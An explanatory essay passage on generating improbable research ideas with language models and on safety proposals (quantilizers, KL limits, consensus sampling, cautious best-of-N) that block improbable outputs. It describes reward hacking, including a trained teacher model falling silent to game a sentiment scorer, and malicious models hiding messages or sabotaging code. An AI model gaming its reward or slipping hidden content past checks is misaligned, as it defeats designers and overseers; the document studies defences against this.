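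Reasoning narrowed the range of ideas further in the study by Chen and colleagues. Turning on thinking mode raised the share of connecting ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This seems to contradict the survey by Bao and colleagues, but that survey compared separate groups of models and measured how far apart their hypotheses were in meaning. Chen and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model and counted types of idea. Both results could be true, because reasoning may lead a model to cover more topics but use a narrower mix of idea types.

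### When novel ideas meet an experiment

The argument against prizing unusual ideas is that many of them don't work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out a language-processing research idea from either a human expert or a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that is now old. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper, which reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from. Other experts had scored the ideas alone in an earlier study.

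| Score out of 10 | Human idea, before → after | AI idea, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored significantly higher on every measure, but their scores fell significantly more once people had tried them. They lost their lead and finished behind, but with only 43 projects the final differences were not significant, so it is uncertain whether the AI ideas were actually worse.

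The trial did not measure how probable any idea was under a model. The AI ideas came from a model's ordinary output, so they may have seemed novel to reviewers even though they were fairly typical for the model. The result is therefore evidence against trusting a first impression of novelty, but only indirect evidence against seeking improbable ideas.

### Separating what is plausible from what is familiar

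Systems for generating research ideas try to balance novelty against soundness, and *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) sorts their methods into five groups: supplying outside knowledge, changing the prompt, searching through many candidates, having several models debate, and further training. Supplying relevant papers keeps a model accurate but can pull its ideas towards well-covered topics. Searching through many candidates covers a wider range of ideas but needs a reliable way to recognise the good ones.

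Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, distinguish two reasons why an idea may be improbable. Its parts may not fit together, or they may fit well but no existing group of researchers has the right background to think of it. Ordinary likelihood penalises both kinds of idea, while their method penalises only the first kind and rewards the second.

They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or a way of testing a model. A small model learned which blocks occur together in papers, and its average log probability for a set of blocks is the coherence score. A second model learned which blocks belong together in a researcher's work. It compares each combination with the past work of 39,791 authors and takes the median similarity among the closest few, so that one unusually broad researcher can't make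 a combination count as familiar. Unavailability is the negative of this figure. After putting both scores on the same scale, the method ranks combinations by

(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

The scores below are invented.

| Combination | Coherence | Unavailability | Total, β = 0 | Total, β = 0.7 | Total, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and sensible | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
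| Unfamiliar and sensible | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| Unfamiliar and muddled | −2.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 1.15 | 2.5 |

Artiles and colleagues rank ideas by coherence and unavailability together, and with β set to 0.7 the ranking picks the idea they want. The ranking would pick the familiar idea if it used only coherence, or the muddled one if it used only unavailability. Because coherence is still a likelihood score, the method penalizes combinations unlike anything in the literature. It can only recombine existing building blocks, so it would miss an idea that needs a new one.

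To test the scores, they rebuilt the method using only papers from before 2025, ranked all 1.14 million possible combinations of three blocks, and counted how many of the top 10,000 appeared in 2025 papers. Across the full ranking, 2,424 combinations appeared in 2025 papers, including 1,411 that had not appeared in any earlier paper.

| β | Found, of 2,424 | Of these, never combined before |
|---|---|---|
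| Chance | 21 | 12 |
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | – |

A moderate weight on unavailability found more new combinations than coherence alone, but lost many familiar ones. One success was the combination behind *Judge Decoding*, which checks a draft model's tokens for correctness instead of likelihood. That combination ranked 1,489th on coherence alone and first with a β of 0.5 or 0.6.

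At a β of 0.6, however, the method was barely better than chance, and the ideas were generated at an even higher β. A low hit rate is partly expected, because an idea that nobody is in a position to think of should take longer than a year to appear. But that also means the test provides little evidence that the ideas are good.

The main test of quality was small, with ten raters each scoring one idea per method. The proposed method tied with Claude Opus 4.7 on overall quality at 4.03. Random combinations scored 3.75, so the model that wrote up the ideas may have made almost any combination sound reasonable.

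The evidence on variety is better. If near-duplicates are counted as partial repeats, the method's 300 ideas amounted to about 225 distinct ones, compared with 57 when Claude chose each combination in a separate request. But when Claude chose all 300 combinations in a single request, the number of distinct ideas rose to 198, so changing the prompt produced most of the gain. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

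### A counterexample anyone can check

Ratings of plausibility matter less when a test takes little effort. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that turn one set of numbers into another using polynomials, formulas built from addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space around each point. The conjecture states that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. This would mean that the first map never sends two different points to the same point.

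Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version of the Jacobian conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the general version in 1939. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, several mathematicians published proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. Computations had also confirmed the two-dimensional version for polynomials up to degree 100. Anyone judging a supposed counterexample by its plausibility could have found good reasons to dismiss it.

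In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted one in three dimensions, found with the company's Claude Fable 5 model. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog, gives the map in full. For a point (x, y, z), and writing u for 1 + xy, the three new coordinates are

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

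Part of the check takes a minute by hand. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), u is −1/2, and the coordinates are

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points therefore map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. The remaining step is a short calculation to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though the two-dimensional version is still open.

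Finding the map was much harder than checking it. By the formula in Tao's post, the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

How probable the map was under the model is unknown. Alpöge had not published the prompts or the model's output when Monash Lens described the discovery. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed that the map is a counterexample using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. The result can be accepted without knowing the map's probability, because the check doesn't depend on it.

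By contrast, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude a couple of days after the announcement whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that no counterexample existed and that the problem was still open. Cook had not given it the map, so it could rely only on what it had learned before the discovery. A reviewing system that relied on memory would have rejected a correct result.

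If a result is easy to check, no likelihood threshold is needed to decide whether to accept it. But the model still has to produce the result first, as it does when training on checkable problems.

### When checking is expensive

Few discoveries are as easy to check as the Jacobian map. Monash Lens contrasts the map with other recent results that language models helped to find, including OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry, which combined ideas from different areas of mathematics. Experts need time to read a long argument unless someone translates it into a form that a program can check. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, 16 mathematicians have signed a declaration warning against announcing AI results before the mathematical community can evaluate them.

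Outside mathematics, some systems use a program to test each proposal. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes FunSearch, which has a language model write programs and keeps those that score well when run. AlphaEvolve works similarly. Such systems can try strange proposals because a failed one uses only a little computing time.

Most research agents have no comparable check. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% reported any method of checking whether their results were new. Nine ran a complete research cycle without human help, but only one of those had outside confirmation built in, and it predates language models. Using a language model to judge results is a poor substitute for outside confirmation. In the evaluation of ChemCrow, a chemistry system, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct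 results from flawed ones.

When every test takes a long time, researchers have to rank ideas by plausibility to some extent. At 103 hours each, testing 100 ideas like those in the trial by Si and colleagues would take one person about five years. Suppose a probable idea works one time in five and an improbable one works one time in fifty. If both take equally long to test, the improbable idea is the better choice only if its success would be worth more than ten times as much. Testing it in a tenth of the time would make up for its lower chance of success.

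A ranking also doesn't have to use likelihood. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on their scientists' ratings, with separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. In biology, it picked the hypothesis that a scientist considered more novel 69% of the time, compared with 49% for the best general-purpose reward model they tested. A laboratory could use the separate scores to give novelty more weight than scientists usually do. But the scientists were rating untested ideas, and in the trial by Si and colleagues, such ratings mostly correlated only weakly with the scores given after the work was done.

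## Safety proposals that use improbability as a reason to block

Trying an improbable research idea usually risks only wasted time, but an improbable action by an autonomous AI system may do irreversible damage. Several safety proposals therefore treat improbability as a reason to block an output. They all start from the problem that the reward a system maximises is seldom exactly what its designers want.

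### Why a high score can mean a bad output

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The program got its best score by circling one spot and repeatedly hitting the same boost, and it never finished the race.

Language models have a similar problem with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the top score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. The reward model will pick such an answer about 1% of the time when N is 10, about 10% when N is 100,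 and about 63% when N is 1,000.

True quality often rises before it falls, because a larger N also produces more good answers. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, average true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. They call this theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows quality to keep rising.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

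*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the quantilizer, a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. A quantilizer needs a base distribution that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected reward, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the top 10% of the base distribution.

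This limits how much more harm the system can do than the base distribution would. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it, then dividing by q makes the kept probabilities sum to one, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let h(a) be the harm that the reward fails to count, and assume it is never negative. The expected harm is then

the sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ the sum of [D(a) / q] × h(a) = (1/q) × the base distribution's expected harm

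Suppose the system trades shares, and a typical trader's decision does an average of $1 of damage that the reward doesn't measure. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's decision will do at most $10 of such damage on average, however inaccurate the reward is. A system that maximised profit would have no such limit and might crash the market.

The same inequality limits how often the quantilizer can pick an excellent action. The table covers the best-scoring action, which the base distribution would choose one time in 100,000.

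| q | Chance of picking the excellent action | Limit on expected harm, relative to the base distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 times |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 times |
| 0.00001 | Certain | 100,000 times |

At q = 0.01, a system that made one decision a day would pick the excellent action about once every three years. A disastrous action with the same base probability and a high score would be just as rare. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models, concludes that these quantilizers gain power only by giving up safety. It adds that the method takes a lot of computation, because a quantilizer has to sample about 1/q outputs to find one in the top fraction q. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that maximise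 a reward, not safer than the language model.

The limit applies to a single decision. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes ten decisions in a row, a particular sequence of ten actions can be up to 10¹⁰ times as probable as it is under the base distribution. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The limit also depends on uncounted harm never being negative. Suppose half of the base actions do $100 of uncounted damage and the other half do $100 of uncounted good. The base distribution's expected harm is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might pick only from the damaging half. Carey extends the guarantee to rewards that underestimate an action's true value by no more than a known amount. Without that bound, imitation or straightforward optimisation gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

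Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so the system that maximised the reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximising systems on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation, which ignores the reward, only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

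### How a limit based on a predictive model can fail

Language-model developers more often use a KL penalty to limit departures from a base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this could fail with a very capable system. The penalty would be reliable if the base distribution exactly matched the behaviour of trusted people, because anything those people would never do would have zero probability. But a base model only predicts what people would do, and its predictions are uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it may give some probability to actions that trusted people would never take.

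Suppose trusted people would never do something, but the base model gives it a probability of 1 in 20,000. The trained system could do it every time with a KL divergence from the base model of only log 20,000, or about 9.9, so a limit of 10 on the total divergence would allow it.

Cohen and colleagues argue that simple behaviours are especially hard to rule out. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that people will do whatever maximises the reward. No data collected before the event can distinguish the two. An ideal predictor gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, but the second hypothesis's program is only slightly longer than the first's. If it is 20 bits longer, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the first's weight.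 Switching to the reward-maximising behaviour then adds at most about 14 nats of KL divergence, however long the system runs afterwards.

More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets, but their cars still encounter road conditions that are missing from the data.

The proof is about an idealised predictor that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained it to write a teacher's half of a conversation, while a copy without this training wrote the student's half. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and higher scores earned the teacher a higher reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher's total KL divergence from the base model was capped at either 10 or 20.

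The teacher learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher often got a silent student and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Short exchanges also left room for many replies. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which the base model assigned more silence a high probability. With a budget of 20, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies.

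Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of conversations.

| First teacher v. second teacher | First judged better | First judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model v. budget of 10 | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model v. budget of 20 | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Budget of 10 v. budget of 20 | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A budget of 10 corresponds to a behaviour the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly ignore remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" even that often. Silence was no less frequent when the conversations were longer but the budget stayed the same, so they recommend that developers track the total divergence instead of the average per token.

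The experiment is good evidence that a system can exploit simple behaviours that a base model fails to rule out. It is weaker evidence of danger, because an unresponsive teacher is a mild failure and the researchers did not test whether the most harmful strategies are also simple. They also discarded one of the four runs with a budget of 10 because its teacher had not learned to earn much reward.

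A KL limit can therefore allow bad behaviour and block good behaviour. A limit of 10 let the teacher fall silent, but it would not let the teacher always use an excellent explanation that the base model gives once in 100 million conversations, since that would require a KL divergence of 18.4. Other measures of distance may be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximise the flawed reward can become more probable, even if the base distribution is perfectly trustworthy.

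### Asking a person for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary predictive model with one that asks for help when it is uncertain. The model keeps several plausible hypotheses about how a trusted person behaves and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the model asks the person what to do.

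| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Probability used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply kindly | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ask a question | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Ask the person | – | – | 0.15 |

An ordinary predictor that weighted both hypotheses equally would give silence a probability of 0.075. The cautious model gives it zero, so no finite KL limit would allow silence. If one of the hypotheses is true, the cautious model never gives an action more probability than the person would. A KL limit based on the cautious model is therefore at least as strict as one based on the person's real behaviour.

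Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, tested this kind of imitator on a toy problem about a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses, one of which was true. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked the agent for help 487 times on average. It lost no clients in any of the 20 runs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved that requests for help become rare over time.

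Nobody knows how to compute such a model at the scale of a language model. It would also tend to exclude unusual answers, because a single plausible hypothesis that gives an answer zero probability is enough to rule it out. When the imitator in the toy problem asked for help, the travel agent chose the restaurant without seeing what the imitator might have suggested, so an original suggestion would be used only if the travel agent had the same idea. Cohen and colleagues accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses people.

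### Requiring several models to agree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses several models instead of a single trusted distribution. The method assumes that a certain number of them are safe but doesn't require knowing which ones. It targets harms that inspection may be unable to find, such as a message hidden in an image or a security flaw planted in a long program.

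With three models, two of them assumed safe, consensus sampling works as follows:

1. Choose one of the three models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Have all three models calculate the probability they would give that answer.
3. Divide the average of the two lowest probabilities by the average of all three, and accept the answer with that probability.
4. If the answer fails, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain, which means giving no answer.

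The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 83% |
| Program that C has sabotaged | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.03 | 0.01% |
| Original program that only A finds likely | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.01% |
| Original program that A and B find likely | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 75% |

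The method treats A's original program exactly like C's sabotaged one. Model A would have produced the original program 3% of the time on its own. In each round of consensus sampling, the chance of producing it is 0.01 (the average of the three models' probabilities) × 0.0001, or one in a million. The program passes easily if a second model also assigns it a high probability.

Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the "lone genius" could also be the malicious model. Their example is a random-number generator that a US standards agency approved for cryptography. It seemed the most elegant design available, but years later it turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor.

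The safety guarantee follows from the same arithmetic. In any round, the chance of producing a given answer equals the average of its two lowest probabilities, which can't exceed its average probability under the two safe models. Summed over all unsafe answers and all R rounds, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the two safe models. If each safe model produces an unsafe answer once in a million times, the risk over ten rounds is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does. The guarantee covers a single prompt, and the risk can build up over many.

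Fewer rounds mean less risk but more abstentions. The overlap between two models is the lower of their two probabilities for each answer, added up over all answers. If the two safe models overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 0.5% for 50. But independently trained models may hardly overlap on long answers, because small differences in wording add up, and the method would then abstain nearly every time. The method is better suited to yes-or-no questions or chemical formulas.

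A small test with an image model gave encouraging results. Two sources produced ordinary images, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each of its images. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. These rates are weak evidence of how often it would abstain in practice, because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

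Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to make models overlap more. The most promising for unusual answers is to restrict a small trusted model's probabilities to valid answers. If the small model would write a valid proof of a theorem once in a billion attempts, the restriction would give all the probability to valid proofs. The overall rarity of valid proofs would then no longer cause a proof to fail, though unusual kinds of proof would still be less probable than common ones. The designers would also need a way to check proofs and an efficient way to find one.

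### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version of consensus sampling that always returns an answer. If every round fails, it shortlists the rejected answers that had the highest chances of acceptance. With three models, two of them assumed safe, the shortlist has two answers, and the method returns the one that received the highest probability from any single model.

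The table shows the results of simulations in which fewer than half of the models were unsafe. In the last two rows, the unsafe models colluded. The third column is 100% minus the other two.

| Method | Answer from a safe model | No answer | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| New version | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Consensus sampling, with collusion | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
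| New version, with collusion | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

Without collusion, unsafe models' share of the answers given fell from about 28% to 17%, but the number of answers they wrote per hundred requests more than doubled. The new version is therefore an improvement only where giving no answer also has drawbacks. These figures are based on which model wrote each answer, not on whether the answer was harmful. The researchers simulated the unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones.

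The safety proof is also less reassuring than it sounds because it treats the chance that every round fails as negligible. Ordinary consensus sampling abstains when every round fails, and in the simulations it abstained 72% of the time. When models overlap very little, a valid answer that has a high probability under only one model could now be returned, but so could a sabotaged one, especially if the unsafe model gives it a very high probability.

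### More cautious best-of-N selection

Other methods keep the single language model and try to stop best-of-N selection from picking answers that exploit the reward model. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which looks for the number of sampled answers at which true quality peaks. It doesn't penalise an answer for being unfamiliar, but sampling fewer answers makes a rare one less likely to appear.

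Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar answers directly. They train a small network on a language model's typical answers to predict the internal state of the reward model as it reads each one. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so its error works as a measure of unfamiliarity:

cautious score = reward − λ × prediction error

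If λ is 1, an original answer with a reward of 2 and an error of 3 gets a cautious score of −1, which ranks it below a routine answer with a reward of 0.5 and no error. An improbable answer may still produce a familiar internal state, so this penalty is not strictly a likelihood gate.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 answers per question. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each table cell gives accuracy at the best-performing number of answers, then at 512.

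| Test | Reward only | Reward and caution | Caution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

With 512 answers for both methods, the cautious method beat ordinary selection on GSM8K by 9.6 percentage points, which is a large gain. The 15.5% gain that Yu and colleagues highlight is a relative figure, and it compares the cautious method at its best with ordinary selection at 512 answers. On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward worked best. These results are evidence for blocking unfamiliar answers when the reward model is poor.

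In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that wasn't in the required format first among 1,000 answers to a question about laundry. Caution moved it down to 996th. For another question, caution moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues think the laundry answer probably looked unfamiliar because it lacked the required format. Caution could easily rank down a correct answer set out in an unusual way for the same reason, and overall accuracy doesn't show how many good answers are lost like this. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method, which Block helped to develop, for rejecting better answers that were only slightly unfamiliar, but they don't compare the two methods on such answers.

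Xu, Kang and colleagues (*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, 2025) correct the reward model instead. They repeatedly use it to pick the best of several answers, then train it to score those picks lower relative to ordinary answers. They also require its scores to stay consistent with the human ratings it was first trained on, so that it doesn't simply lower every score. On a standard summarisation test, summaries chosen by best-of-N selection with the corrected reward model beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%.

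Xu and colleagues then trained a language model on the corrected rewards without any KL penalty. The model moved far from its starting distribution and still wrote good summaries, which generally matched or beat those from methods that use such a penalty. Distance from the base model therefore doesn't always mean that a system is exploiting its reward. But their theoretical guarantee covers only the kinds of answers that appear in the rating data, so it doesn't ensure that the corrected reward model will fairly score a kind of answer absent from that data.
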